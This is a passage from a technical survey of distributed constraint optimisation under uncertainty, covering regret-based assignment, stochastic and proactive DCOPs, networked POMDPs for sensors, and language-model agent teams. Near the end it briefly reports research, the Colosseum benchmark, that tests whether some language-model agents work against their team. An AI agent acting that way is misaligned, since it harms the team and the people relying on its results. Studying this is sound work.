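A crew at the school has its maximum regret, 7, if the school is worth 0 and the clinic 7. A crew at the clinic has its maximum regret, 9, if the clinic is worth 5 and the school 14. Minimax regret therefore selects the school, although the clinic has the higher average value.

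With one crew and two tasks, the rule amounts to adding each task's best and worst rewards and choosing the task with the larger sum, here 14 against 12. The middle state doesn't affect the choice, and neither does the probability of the state with the reward of 14. The rule would still choose the school if the crew had good reason to think that state very rare.

A more cautious rule, maximin, selects the assignment with the best worst-case reward. Here it would choose the clinic, which earns at least 5. Wu and Jennings reject maximin because every rescue might fail in the worst case, and the rule would then give responders no reason to attempt any.

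### Combining Max-Sum with constraint generation

A team with 20 tasks and 20 states per task faces 20²⁰ combinations of states, far too many to list. Wu and Jennings use constraint generation, which adds difficult cases one at a time. For the school and the clinic, it could go like this:

1. The crew starts with any choice, say the clinic.
2. The algorithm looks for the case in which this choice loses most. It finds the school at 14 and the clinic at 5, a loss of 9, and saves this case as a "witness".
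3. It selects the choice with the smallest worst loss over the saved witnesses. The school loses nothing in the only witness so far, so the crew switches.
4. It looks for the school's worst case and finds the school at 0 and the clinic at 7, a loss of 7. This becomes the second witness.
5. Over both witnesses, the school's worst loss is 7 and the clinic's is 9. The school remains the choice, and no other case makes it lose more than 7, so the algorithm stops.

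Two witnesses were enough, out of nine combinations of states. In Wu and Jennings's experiments, the number was usually below ten.

Max-Sum, the message-passing method from the disaster-response work, performs both halves of the search. It finds a new witness by selecting, in each task's table, the state that is worst for the current assignment relative to an alternative, and using ordinary Max-Sum messages to find the alternative with the largest total gain. It chooses a new assignment using messages that contain a list of losses for each value, with one entry per witness.

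Wu and Jennings state that the method finds the best answer when the factor graph has no cycles, and they give an error bound for graphs in which they have to cut edges. But the proof seems to have a gap. When the method compares partial assignments in a table, it forwards only the list of losses whose maximum is smallest. Suppose one partial assignment loses 5 and 0 in two witnesses, and another loses 3 in both. The method forwards the second list. If the other tasks then add losses of 0 and 10, the second assignment has a worst loss of 13, while the discarded one would have had 10.

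### Hundreds of responders

The test scenario was a nuclear accident with moving radioactive clouds that the responders could not see. Medics, firefighters, soldiers and transporters had to protect people, animals, food and fuel. There were twice as many tasks as responders, and each task had 20 possible states.

With three responders, a centralised version of constraint generation took 0.7 seconds and the Max-Sum version took 2.2. With ten responders, the centralised version had not finished after two hours, while the Max-Sum version took 19 seconds. With 100 responders and 200 tasks, the Max-Sum version took about ten and a half minutes.

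To measure the quality of the assignments, Wu and Jennings adapted DSA, a local search algorithm, to the same problem. They then let the hidden states change at random and averaged the rewards over 100 runs:

| Responders | Tasks | DSA version | Max-Sum version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 2,118 | 5,294 |
| 50 | 100 | 3,939 | 7,415 |
| 100 | 200 | 11,462 | 23,797 |
| 200 | 400 | 26,243 | 46,805 |

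Measuring the actual loss requires knowing the best assignment, which was possible only for teams of up to seven responders. For teams of seven, the loss was 13 with Max-Sum and 1,766 with DSA.

The results show that a large team can compute a regret-based assignment and that Max-Sum does this much better than DSA. They are weaker evidence on whether minimising regret is the right goal, because Wu and Jennings did not test the obvious alternative of treating all states as equally likely and maximising the average. That simpler method might have done as well or better, since the scores in the table are themselves averages.

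### When the probabilities are known

In a stochastic DCOP, each table entry is a known probability distribution, as in Atlas and Decker's work on the Coordinators missions. Atlas and Decker chose in advance a rule for handling risk. In *Stochastic Dominance in Stochastic DCOPs for Risk-Sensitive Applications*, Nguyen, Yeoh and Lau (2012) instead keep every assignment that some risk-averse team might prefer.

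An example from Le, Fioretto and colleagues, in *ER-DCOPs* (2016), shows how the criteria differ. Two rovers collect soil samples on Mars, and an assistant robot can help one of them. The ground is even with a probability of 12% and uneven otherwise. The expected numbers of samples are:

| Assistant helps | Even ground | Uneven ground | Overall average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover 1 | 65 | 39 | 42.12 | 1 |
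| Rover 2 | 61 | 40 | 42.52 | 4 |

Helping rover 2 gives the highest mean, but helping rover 1 minimises the maximum regret. Whatever the ground is like, a team that helps rover 1 can expect at most one sample fewer than it would get from the best choice for that ground.

Le and colleagues propose a third criterion, expected regret, which weights each regret by the probability of that type of ground. This gives 0.88 × 1 = 0.88 for rover 1 and 0.12 × 4 = 0.48 for rover 2, so the assistant should help rover 2. Choosing the assignment with the lowest expected regret is always the same as choosing the one with the highest mean, because expected regret is the average of the best achievable results minus the assignment's average result, and the average of the best achievable results is the same for every assignment.

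Stochastic dominance compares whole distributions. If F(t) is the probability that the reward is at most t, assignment A dominates assignment B when

∫ [F_A(t) − F_B(t)] dt ≤ 0, integrating from minus infinity up to r, for every r

The integral of F up to r is the average shortfall below a target of r. A therefore dominates B if its average shortfall is no larger than B's for every target. An assignment can dominate another only if its mean is at least as high.

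Neither choice dominates in the Mars example. Suppose the rovers succeed or fail independently on a given type of ground. For a target of 30 samples, the average shortfall is 7.3 if the assistant helps rover 1 and 6.8 if it helps rover 2. For a target of 50, the shortfalls are 12.5 and 16.1. Helping rover 1 gives a 72% chance of at least 50 samples, compared with 54% for rover 2. A team that badly needs 50 samples should therefore help rover 1, even though the mean number of samples is lower.

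Dominance is useful in a distributed search because agents can apply it to partial assignments. If one partial assignment dominates another, it still does after the same independent reward is added to both, so an agent can safely discard the dominated one. This avoids the difficulty Atlas and Decker had in comparing partial schedules under a risk rule. However, the rewards must be independent, which would rule out missions where one crash affects several tasks.

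Nguyen and colleagues built this test into DPOP and tried it on simulated networks of mobile sensors. With 25 sensors and a strongly risk-averse rule, the chosen assignment had a mean about 3% below the highest possible and a standard deviation 36% lower. The search took 82 seconds instead of a quarter of a second and sent about 300 times as much data, because the agents had to forward many candidates. The published totals are higher than the stated signal ranges allow, so the settings may be misreported, but both methods solved the same problems.

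Le and colleagues compared the actual losses from expected regret and minimax regret on 1,000 random problems in each of three settings. In the setting with five possible sets of probabilities, the average loss was 12.3 with expected regret and 17.2 with minimax regret. Across the settings, expected regret did better in 36% to 47% of problems and worse in 20% to 28%. Expected regret had an advantage because it was given the true likelihood of each set of probabilities, which minimax regret does not use. A fairer test of minimax regret would give both methods wrong estimates.

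### Planning several rounds in advance

The methods described so far choose one assignment. In *Proactive Dynamic Distributed Constraint Optimization* (2016), Hoang, Fioretto and colleagues plan a sequence of assignments for a problem that changes in partly predictable ways, which they model as a proactive dynamic DCOP.

Each chance variable, such as the traffic on a road, changes from one round to the next with known probabilities. If T(ω′, ω) is the probability of moving from state ω′ to state ω, the agents can forecast the state in round t:

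pₜ(ω) = Σ pₜ₋₁(ω′) T(ω′, ω), summing over ω′

They use these forecasts to calculate Fₜ(x), the expected reward of assignment x in round t. Changing a decision between rounds costs c. The agents look for the sequence x₀, …, x_h that maximises

Σ γᵗ [Fₜ(xₜ) − c Δ(xₜ, xₜ₊₁)] + L(x_h), summing over t from 0 to h − 1

Here Δ is the number of decisions that change, and the discount factor γ, which is below 1, gives later rounds less weight. The last term, L, is the discounted expected reward from keeping the final assignment permanently.

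A later article, Hoang, Fioretto and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive Dynamic Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, applies the model to weather radars that use energy when they turn. Suppose a radar can face north or south in each of two rounds. Facing north has an expected reward of 10 and then 4, facing south has 8 and then 9, and turning costs 3. Ignoring the discount, the main options are:

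| Approach | Directions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Solve each round as it comes | North, then south | 10 − 3 + 9 = 16 |
| Plan both rounds together | South, then south | 8 + 9 = 17 |

If turning the radar carried no penalty, it would face north and then south under both approaches, for a reward of 19. Only the penalty connects the rounds, because the radar's direction does not affect the weather. Without the penalty, the agents could plan each round separately and lose no reward.

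Solving again lets the team use what it has seen since the start. Suppose the rain in the second round is equally likely to be in the north or the south, and a radar earns 10 for facing it and nothing otherwise. A fixed plan earns 5 on average. A radar that sees the rain and turns when necessary, losing 3 for each turn, earns 10 − 0.5 × 3 = 8.5 on average.

### How well planning ahead works

The 2016 experiments compared planning algorithms only with one another, so they cannot show whether planning beats solving again at each step. The 2022 article compares the two approaches directly and reports that they excel on different kinds of problems. Some of its tests also account for how long the agents take to find a solution and how long they can then use it. When computation is slow, a team that solves again in every round has less time to benefit from each new assignment.

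In 2016, Hoang and colleagues ran each agent on its own computer. Their exact method turns the whole plan into one ordinary DCOP, in which each variable's value is a complete sequence of choices. With three choices and four rounds, a variable has 3⁴ = 81 possible values. The method worked for six agents but not for eight. A local search based on MGM handled 16 agents in about two seconds, and its plans were within about 2% of an upper bound on the best possible result. The local search did less well at scheduling meetings, where the rules about times and rooms are hard constraints. With 12 agents, it failed to find a valid schedule in 14% of the problems.

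Both papers classify the planning problem as PSPACE-complete if the number of rounds is not too large. This seems to overstate its difficulty. Anyone can quickly check whether a proposed plan reaches a given total by forecasting the probabilities for each round and adding up the expected rewards. This would put the problem in NP, along with ordinary COPs. The problem is easier than a Dec-POMDP because it leaves out two things that make team planning hard.

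In a proactive dynamic DCOP, the random variables change independently of the agents' actions, as the weather does. The model therefore cannot properly represent a scout's risk of crashing, which depends on the team's choices. The rover example does let a decision change the chance of success, but only for a single round.

The agents also cannot react to later observations, because they fix the whole sequence in advance. An ordinary COP's single assignment has the same limitation. Hoang and colleagues also discuss Markovian dynamic DCOPs, in which agents observe the current state and can respond to it. Those models assume that the agents can see the state, but a transport that misses a crash cannot.

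### Robots that wait where they may be needed

A team can also prepare for problems by positioning its robots well. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards* (Rossano, Lim and How, 2025) studies a disaster team with search robots and larger support robots. The support robots normally repair infrastructure, but a search robot may run into debris that only a support robot can clear. The paper uses an auction rather than a DCOP, but the auction also assigns robots to tasks to maximise a shared reward.

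For each search, the model includes the probability that it will need support and an estimate of when the robots will find out whether it does. Several support robots may be close enough to help when only one is needed. Suppose a search worth 400 has a 50% chance of needing support, and a support robot must give up a repair worth 100 to wait nearby. The first robot to wait adds 200 − 100 = 100 to the expected total. A second robot adds nothing to the search and gives up another repair. If each robot considers only its own prospects, both will wait, and the team's expected total from them will be 200 instead of 300.

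Rossano and colleagues have each robot bid how much it would raise the whole team's expected reward by taking a task. Only the highest bid wins each round, because two assignments that are each worthwhile alone may work poorly together. Robots can also take over tasks that others have won if this helps the team.

The method can respond to problems that nobody anticipated. A robot compares its actual progress with its expected progress, and the further it falls behind, the higher the estimated chance that it will need help. A support robot can then start moving closer before the search has failed. A purely reactive planner would respond only after the failure and might miss the deadline.

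The researchers tested this in 40 simulated environments with three search robots, three support robots and ten tasks. The "redundant" method in the table treats support as a separate task and sends robots to it in advance.

| Type of disturbance | Reactive | Redundant | Joint bids | Gain over reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious, develops fast | 1,401 | 1,466 | 1,551 | 10.7% |
| Serious, develops slowly | 1,170 | 1,236 | 1,306 | 11.6% |
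| Minor, develops fast | 1,598 | 1,626 | 1,688 | 5.7% |
| Minor, develops slowly | 1,486 | 1,518 | 1,580 | 6.3% |

For serious, fast disturbances, the average number of missed searches fell from 0.56 to 0.22. The gain over the redundant method was smaller, at 4% to 6%, so a fair part of the benefit came just from sending help early. The gain over the reactive planner was largest for serious disturbances that developed slowly, which gave the support robots the most time to move.

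Every robot must receive every other robot's bid in each round, and the robots exchange tasks often, which adds more rounds. Rossano and colleagues acknowledge that this much communication makes the method almost impractical without a central planner. If all the robots have the same information, each can run the whole auction itself and reach the same answer. The model also assumes that a support robot still on its way learns immediately whether a search needs it.

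## Sensor networks with hidden targets: constraint graphs over policies

A support robot that waits near a search is preparing for one event, but to prepare for every event, each agent needs a policy. In *Networked Distributed POMDPs*, Nair, Varakantham and colleagues (2005) present the ND-POMDP, a constraint graph in which each agent is a variable whose value is a complete policy. The model accounts for chance and missed observations, yet each constraint table involves only a few neighbouring agents.

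The test problem has up to five fixed sensors and two moving targets. A sensor can scan in one direction at a time or switch off. To track a target, two sensors must scan its location at the same time, which earns 90 for target 1 and 70 for target 2. A sensor that scans a place with no target loses 5. The targets appear, move and disappear with known probabilities. A sensor misses a target 20% of the time and reports an absent target 10% of the time. The radar team described earlier rounded such probabilities to labels before allocating its radars, but here the planning uses the probabilities directly.

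### The model and its assumptions

An ND-POMDP divides the state s into a local state sᵢ for each agent and a part sᵤ that no agent can influence. In the test problem, sᵤ consists of the targets' positions, and the sensors have no local states.

The first is that agents do not interfere with one another. An agent's next local state depends only on its own action, its current local state and sᵤ. The same is true of what it observes, except that observations depend on the new state. The probabilities therefore multiply:

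P(s′ | s, a) = Pᵤ(sᵤ′ | sᵤ) × Πᵢ Pᵢ(sᵢ′ | sᵢ, sᵤ, aᵢ)

O(o | a, s′) = Πᵢ Oᵢ(oᵢ | sᵢ′, sᵤ′, aᵢ)

The second is that the reward is a sum over small groups of agents, which Nair and colleagues call links:

R(s, a) = Σₗ Rₗ(sₗ, sᵤ, aₗ)

Here sₗ and aₗ are the local states and actions of the agents in link l. Each pair of sensors that can scan the same place forms a link.

These conditions are looser than the earlier conditions for splitting a team into single-agent problems. Those conditions required a separate reward for each agent. Here, two sensors can share a reward, so they still have to coordinate.

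### Why the expected value splits

Suppose every agent has a fixed policy, and let h be the observation histories of all the agents. The expected reward from step t onwards is a sum with one term for each link:

Vₜ(s, h) = Σₗ Vₜ,ₗ(sₗ, sᵤ, hₗ)

Nair and colleagues prove this by working backwards:

1. At the last step, the only reward left is the immediate one, which is a sum over links by assumption.
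2. Suppose the value at step t + 1 is also such a sum. The value at step t is the immediate reward plus the average of that sum over everything that could happen next.
3. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so each link can be averaged separately.
4. The probability of each outcome is a product with one factor for the targets and one for each agent. An agent outside the link has no effect on the link's value, so the probabilities of its possible outcomes add up to 1 and its factor disappears.
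5. Only the targets and the link's own members remain. The same argument then applies to step t − 1, and so on back to the start.

The last two steps depend on the first assumption. If an outsider's action could change a member's state, that member's factor would still contain the outsider's action, so the link's value would also depend on the outsider's policy.

Take three sensors in a row, with target 1 between sensors 1 and 2 and target 2 between sensors 2 and 3. Suppose each target is present half the time, and ignore the cost of scanning. Sensor 1 always scans for target 1 and sensor 3 always scans for target 2, so sensor 2 decides which pair can succeed. Over two steps, some of its policies are:

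| Policy for sensor 2 | Link 1–2 | Link 2–3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 both times | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Target 1, then target 2 | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Target 1, then stay only after a detection | 81 | 19.25 | 100.25 |

In the last row, link 1–2 earns 45 at the first step. In this model a sensor's reading reflects the targets' positions after they have moved, so sensor 2 detects target 1 and finds it there at the second step with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which adds 36. Sensor 2 detects nothing with probability 0.55 and turns to target 2, which is there half the time, adding 0.55 × 0.5 × 70 = 19.25.

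If sensor 3 switched off at the second step, the team would lose only the 19.25. This locality lets the agents use DCOP methods, because an agent choosing its policy needs to know only its neighbours' policies.

The saving is large, but it does not stop the number of policies from exploding. With three actions and two possible observations, four sensors in a chain have three links, and the numbers are:

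| Steps | Policies for one sensor | Joint policies for four sensors | Entries in the three link tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 81 | 27 |
| 2 | 27 | 531,441 | 2,187 |
| 3 | 2,187 | about 2.3 × 10¹³ | about 14 million |
| 4 | about 14 million | about 4.2 × 10²⁸ | about 6.2 × 10¹⁴ |

A fifth sensor at the end of the chain adds only one table, but a fourth step makes every table millions of times larger.

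### Improving one policy at a time

Nair and colleagues' first algorithm, LID-JESP, is a local search. It combines a DCOP-style exchange of messages with JESP, a method from *Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (Nair, Tambe and colleagues) in which agents take turns to improve their policies. LID-JESP works like this:

1. Every agent picks a random policy and sends it to its neighbours.
2. Each agent finds its best policy on the assumption that its neighbours will keep theirs. This is a single-agent POMDP whose hidden state includes the neighbours' observation histories.
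3. The agents tell their neighbours how much they could gain. As in MGM, only the agent with the largest gain in its neighbourhood changes, and it sends out its new policy.
4. The agents repeat steps 2 and 3 until nobody can gain. They confirm this by passing counters across the network.

Every change raises the team's total, because a change affects only the agent's own links and two neighbours never change in the same round. The search can still get stuck when an improvement requires two agents to change at the same time, as in the Coordinators example, where the agents could gain only if both moved their meeting.

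Nair and colleagues compared LID-JESP with JESP and with a version of LID-JESP that treated every pair of sensors as neighbours. They used chains of three and four sensors and a P-shaped network of five, with horizons of up to six steps. At the longer horizons, LID-JESP was about ten times as fast as either alternative, partly because distant sensors can change their policies in the same round. In the five-sensor network with a two-step horizon, LID-JESP took an average of 4.2 rounds, compared with 5.8 for the all-neighbours version and 10.6 for JESP. Tambe and colleagues report that the three methods found policies of similar value, although JESP often stopped at a slightly worse one.

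A sensor with many neighbours is still a bottleneck because it has to consider every combination of their histories. Kim, Nair and colleagues (2006), in *Exploiting Locality of Interaction in Networked Distributed POMDPs*, removed much of this work by calculating the value of each link separately and adding the results before choosing an action. By the fourth decision, each neighbour has eight possible histories, so four neighbours have 4,096 combinations but only 32 individual histories. In a cross-shaped network whose central sensor has four neighbours, this method made a four-step search more than ten times as fast without changing the policies it found.

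Kim and colleagues also let neighbours change in the same round, each with a probability of 0.9. This was faster too, but it lowered rewards in three of the four networks they tested.

### Finding the best joint policy

The second algorithm from 2005, GOA, is guaranteed to find the best joint policy. *Letting loose a SPIDER on a network of POMDPs* (Varakantham, Marecki and colleagues, 2007) describes it as DPOP applied to policies. Each sensor reports its best reward for each of its parent's policies, just as the rescuers in the first example reported their best reward for each of a neighbour's choices, but a parent may have thousands of policies where the neighbour had two choices.

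This works directly on a tree. If the graph has cycles, GOA picks a few agents whose removal would leave a tree and repeats the search for every combination of their policies. With 2,187 policies per sensor, removing one sensor requires 2,187 searches.

Varakantham and colleagues' SPIDER algorithm finds the same answer by branch and bound, the method Nair and Tambe used to search helicopter allocations. It fixes one sensor's policy at a time, starting at the root of the tree. For the sensors still without a policy, it calculates an upper bound by assuming that they can see the targets perfectly. In the paper's example, the search finds a joint policy worth 234, so it can skip any branch with a bound of 232.

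A faster version first considers partial policies, such as "scan east first", so that one bound can rule out a whole family of policies. With three steps, it was 230 times as fast as GOA on the chain of three sensors and 58 times as fast on the chain of four. SPIDER also solved the star-shaped networks of four and five sensors, which GOA could not solve within 10,000 seconds, but it did not solve the P-shaped network.

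Users can also allow SPIDER a limited error. With an allowance of 5, it also skips a branch with a bound of 238, because 234 + 5 is more than 238. The total error is at most the allowance multiplied by the number of sensors at the ends of the tree's branches. On the five-sensor star, an allowance of 30 sped up the search by a further factor of 15. In the three-step tests, the approximate versions lost less than 20% of the best possible reward.

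GOA spreads its calculations among the agents, whereas SPIDER computes all the policies centrally before the sensors start operating. In both cases, the sensors follow their policies independently.

### Fifteen sensors

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Marecki, Gupta and colleagues, 2008) represents each policy as a small finite-state machine, since a sensor may not need a different instruction for every possible history. Each state specifies an action, and each observation leads to the next state. With three actions and two observations, there are only 144 two-state machines, however many steps the mission has.

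Their algorithm, FANS, starts with small machines and adds states where they seem useful. On the chain of four sensors with six steps, it took 0.73 seconds, compared with 309 for LID-JESP. It also handled networks of up to 15 sensors with three steps. The table compares adding states to every sensor with the fastest rule for choosing which sensors get more:

| Network | Reward, states added everywhere | Reward, fastest rule |
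|---|---|---|
| 4 sensors, chain | 226.6 | 226.6 |
| 5 sensors, star | 114.4 | 90.1 |
| 7 sensors, H shape | 142.8 | 106.7 |
| 11 sensors, helix | 113.3 | 32.2 |
| 15 sensors, three-dimensional | 332.4 | 278.2 |

Adding states everywhere took more than 10,000 seconds on the last two networks, so its rewards there come from the best policies found in the first 10,000 seconds. Marecki and colleagues say the fastest rule can lose up to 35% of the reward, but their results for the helix show a 72% loss. Small machines can be poor substitutes for full policies if the wrong sensors get the extra states.

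Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues (2014), in *Exploiting Separability in Multiagent Planning with Continuous-State MDPs*, returned to exact planning. Their planner works centrally, choosing everyone's instructions for one step at a time. To do this in a general Dec-POMDP, it must track the probability of every combination of states and histories that the plan could produce. They proved that in an ND-POMDP it is enough to track these probabilities for each link separately. The longest missions they solved within 1,000 seconds were:

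| Network | Sensors | Steps | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| P shape | 5 | 7 | 231 |
| H shape | 7 | 8 | 261 |
| Helix | 11 | 6 | 141 |
| Three-dimensional | 15 | 7 | 273 |
| Three-dimensional, different target paths | 15 | 7 | 104 |

The planner could handle missions of about the same length with three times as many sensors. This is strong evidence that local interactions make large teams manageable. Long missions remain difficult, and Dibangoye and colleagues note that finding the best joint policy for an ND-POMDP is still NEXP-complete.

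Dibangoye and colleagues also report rewards up to three times as high as those from FANS, but this comparison is doubtful. For the P-shaped network with three steps, Marecki and colleagues reported a reward of 143.9 for FANS, within 5% of an upper bound. Dibangoye and colleagues give 198.1 for FANS and 332.0 for the best policy. Both figures exceed that bound, so the two papers must have used different versions of the problem. It would also be surprising if FANS came within 5% of the best possible reward on one version and fell 40% short on the other.

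### When one agent's loss changes another's job

Fixed sensors fit the model well because turning one sensor does not move a target or blind another sensor, and only sensors with overlapping views share a reward. The model also allows a sensor to break down, since its local state can include "broken".

The helicopter mission violates the first assumption, because a transport's safety depends on what the scouts have done. A designer could move some of this dependence into the reward by counting a delivery only if the scout had cleared the route in time. But the transport still could not react to the loss of a scout, because its observations can depend only on its own state and on things that no agent controls. In an ND-POMDP, the transport therefore cannot observe the event that should trigger a reallocation in Nair and Tambe's model, the RMTDP.

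If a designer drops the first assumption, the expected value is still a sum, but its terms involve larger groups of agents. In a convoy where each vehicle clears the road for the one behind it, the last vehicle's reward at the first step depends only on its own policy. At the second step it also depends on the policy of the vehicle in front, and at the third step on the policies of the two vehicles in front. With 2,187 policies per vehicle, a table for those three vehicles would have about 10.5 billion entries, compared with 4.8 million for a pair. In a long mission, a single table could cover the whole convoy.

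Dibangoye and colleagues show that their result about splitting the value also holds for a general Dec-POMDP if one group contains every agent, but then the split saves no computation.

In a more recent kind of model, the transition-decoupled model, one agent can change certain facts in another agent's part of the world, such as whether a route is clear. The transport can then plan using a summary of the scout's policy, for example a 70% chance that the route will be clear by step 3, without knowing the whole policy. This works well when there are few possible summaries. If the scout affects the transport in many ways and at many times, there may be almost as many summaries as policies.

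*Introducing Communication in Dis-POMDPs with Locality of Interaction* (Tasaki, Yabu and colleagues, 2009) also extends the ND-POMDP, by adding communication. A transport could learn from messages about a crash that it cannot observe, but the convoy would still have large groups, because one vehicle's actions affect the next even when they communicate.

### Learning a value for each link

All these planners need a model of how the targets move and how often the sensors are wrong. In *Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Networked Distributed POMDPs*, Zhang and Lesser point out that accurate models are often hard to obtain. Their agents learn from experience instead and use DCOP techniques to coordinate what they learn.

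The basic idea is to keep a separate estimate of future reward for each link. If Qₗ is the estimate for link l, the agents choose the joint action that maximises

Σₗ Qₗ(hₗ, aₗ)

This is an ordinary DCOP because the histories are already fixed when the agents choose. Suppose link 1–2 has an estimate of 60 for scanning for target 1, and link 2–3 has an estimate of 40 for scanning for target 2. Sensor 2 therefore scans for target 1. If nothing is there, sensors 1 and 2 lose 5 each. A simple learning rule that ignores later rewards might move the estimate halfway from 60 to −10, which gives 25. This is below 40, so sensor 2 will scan for target 2 next time.

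Zhang and Lesser's method can learn the best joint policy if the problem has a property they call groupwise observability, which roughly means that the agents in each link can work out their shared situation by pooling their observations. In their experiments, it did much better than nearly optimal policies that other methods had computed in advance. However, some of the improvement may have come from communication, because their agents communicated both while learning and while working, and the agents following the precomputed policies did not.

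Nair and colleagues trace a similar idea to the coordination graphs of Guestrin and colleagues. In that work, a central program computes the value function, and the agents use the graph to choose their actions together. The agents in the 2019 paper on multi-agent Thompson sampling also learn over such a graph, but they do not have to track a hidden state that changes over time.

Some of the 2026 work on Dec-POMDPs exploits other kinds of structure. Karabulut and Braun's method of counting policies suits teams in which everyone affects everyone else but many members are interchangeable, whereas a constraint graph suits teams whose members differ but affect only a few neighbours. A large rescue team may have neither kind of structure if its members have different skills and losing one can change the work of all the others.

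## Teams of language-model agents

In most of the earlier cases, a designer translated the team's job into variables and tables of numbers. A language model can work from a description in ordinary words instead. Researchers combine language models with constraint optimisation in three ways. They use constraint problems to test how well language-model agents coordinate, let people state a problem in words for a solver, and give the agents parts of a classical algorithm as guidance.

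### Constraint problems as a test

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether some language-model agents work against their team, for example when allocating software tickets. It uses distributed constraint optimisation problems (DCOPs), in which each variable belongs to an agent. These problems are convenient for this test because researchers can compare the team's total with the best possible total. *Colosseum* measures the gap between the two as regret.

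They preferred a single-step DCOP to a Dec-POMDP because it states the team's goal explicitly, needs little computation to recalculate the total after a few agents' choices change, and has no later steps. Leaving out chance is an advantage for this purpose, because in a longer mission a low score might come from the agents' choices or from later events in the environment.

In *Terrarium*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had already tested three OpenAI models on similar problems. Scores ranged from 0 for the worst possible result to 100 for the best. Teams of ten GPT-4.1 agents averaged 83 at scheduling meetings, and teams of six averaged 58 at choosing outfits whose colours had to match or differ. The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, had the highest average at planning home energy use, 77 against 66 for GPT-4.1. But it often left variables without a value, and the researchers excluded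 those runs, so its average is probably too high.

*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tests teams on five classic problems from distributed computing. One is graph colouring, which the paper describes as a way to assign roles. Each colour is a role, such as planning or coding, and linked agents must have different roles. The agents send messages to their neighbours for a fixed number of rounds, then answer. A team scores only if every agent's answer is right.

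In networks of 4 to 16 agents, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 99% of the problems in which all agents had to agree on a value, but only 62% of the colouring problems. GPT-4.1 mini solved 5% of the colouring problems. With 100 agents, the success rate of Gemini 2.0 Flash fell to nearly zero on all five tasks.

The strict scoring exaggerates this fall. If each agent independently made a mistake 3% of the time, a team of 16 would be entirely correct in 61% of cases and a team of 100 in only 5%. But the transcripts also show coordination problems. Some agents agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out, and others followed their own strategy without telling their neighbours. Agents also tended to believe what their neighbours told them, including false claims about the network.

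### Instructing a solver in words

Mahmud, Benhamou Goldfajn and Zilberstein (2025), in *Distributed Multi-Agent Coordination Using Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, developed a framework in which people give agents instructions as text or images. The agents have to infer the variables, domains and constraints. The framework has four types of agent, which differ in how much they leave to the language model:

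| Type of agent | What runs the search | What the language model does |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | An ordinary DCOP algorithm | Nothing |
| Instruction-following | An ordinary DCOP algorithm | Picks the best value in each round |
| Conversational | An ordinary DCOP algorithm | Agrees on a cost table with each neighbour beforehand |
| Simulating | The language model | Decides every step, including when to send messages |

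The experiments used a version of DSA, the local search in which agents change their values with a certain probability. An instruction-following agent first describes each of its constraints to the neighbour that shares it. In each round, it tells the language model what its neighbours have chosen and asks for the best value in response. It usually adopts that value, but 10% of the time it picks one at random, which helps the team escape poor assignments.

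Two neighbours may interpret their shared constraint differently. Suppose agent X thinks their colours should match and agent Y thinks they should differ. Whenever X copies Y's colour, Y has a reason to change, so they may never settle. An ordinary DCOP avoids this because both agents use the same cost table. Conversational agents try to restore that agreement by exchanging their cost tables and revising them. If they still disagree after a set number of rounds, they can use the average or the higher of their two costs.

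Mahmud and colleagues tested the agents on colouring problems in text, colouring problems with preferences shown in charts, and meeting scheduling. Each test had ten problems with 10 agents, 23 links and four values per variable. These are the average costs for colouring in text, where lower is better:

| Language model | Instruction-following | Conversational | Simulating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.1 | 111.5 | 89.5 |
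| GPT-4o | 100.5 | 97.4 | 103.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.3 | 103.3 | 159.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 117.8 | 160.2 | 159.2 |

Ordinary DSA with the correct cost tables averaged 74.9, and random choices averaged 161.1. The best language-model team therefore achieved about 85% of DSA's improvement over random choices. The simulating agents based on Llama and Qwen did no better than chance. The simulations followed the algorithm perfectly for the first ten rounds, but later only about 65% of decisions did.

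Conversational agents usually had higher average costs than instruction-following ones, which suggests that writing a good cost table is harder than picking a good value. But an agreed table lets the team calculate its total cost and keep the best assignment it has found. With Llama, that best assignment cost 82.7 on average. Instruction-following agents cannot identify their best assignment this way because they have no agreed costs to add up.

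The researchers also trained a much smaller model, with 0.4 billion parameters, on 8,000 decisions for each type of agent. In random networks of 50 agents, its instruction-following version had an average cost of 420.2, almost the same as the 422.5 for DSA and well below the 512.6 for GPT-4o-mini. The small model had learned to copy DSA's decisions from text, but only for prompts similar to those in its training, so it would not be much use for a new kind of task.

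Another design uses the language model only as a translator. In *Integrating LLMs and Digital Twins for Adaptive Multi-Robot Task Allocation in Construction* (2025), a language model turns a written update from a building site into constraints, such as two tasks that must not happen at the same time. A separate optimiser then allocates the robots. This avoids the errors that arise when a language model simulates the algorithm, but the allocation still depends on the translation.

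### Giving agents part of an algorithm

AgentsNet leaves every agent to invent its own strategy. Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination*, tested whether parts of a known algorithm would help. They used three of the AgentsNet tasks and added a harder, global form of each:

| Task | Local form | Global form |
|---|---|---|
| Colouring | Linked agents differ, with one more colour than the most neighbours any agent has | Linked agents differ, with only three colours |
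| Matching | Form pairs until no two unpaired agents are neighbours | Form as many pairs as possible |
| Vertex cover | Select agents so that every link has a selected agent at one end, with nobody unnecessary | Do this with as few agents as possible |

In the local form of colouring, an agent with four neighbours has at least five colours to choose from, so at least one is always free. With three colours, choices made elsewhere in the network may leave an agent with no free colour.

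The guidance came from a simple algorithm that gives some agents priority over their neighbours. Its main procedure sets the order of the steps, and its helper functions carry out particular steps. One helper function proposes a random colour from those still available or, if none is left, the colour least common among the neighbours. The agents received either no guidance or one of four versions: a description of the helper functions in words, pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) for those functions, pseudocode for the main procedure alone, or pseudocode for the whole algorithm.

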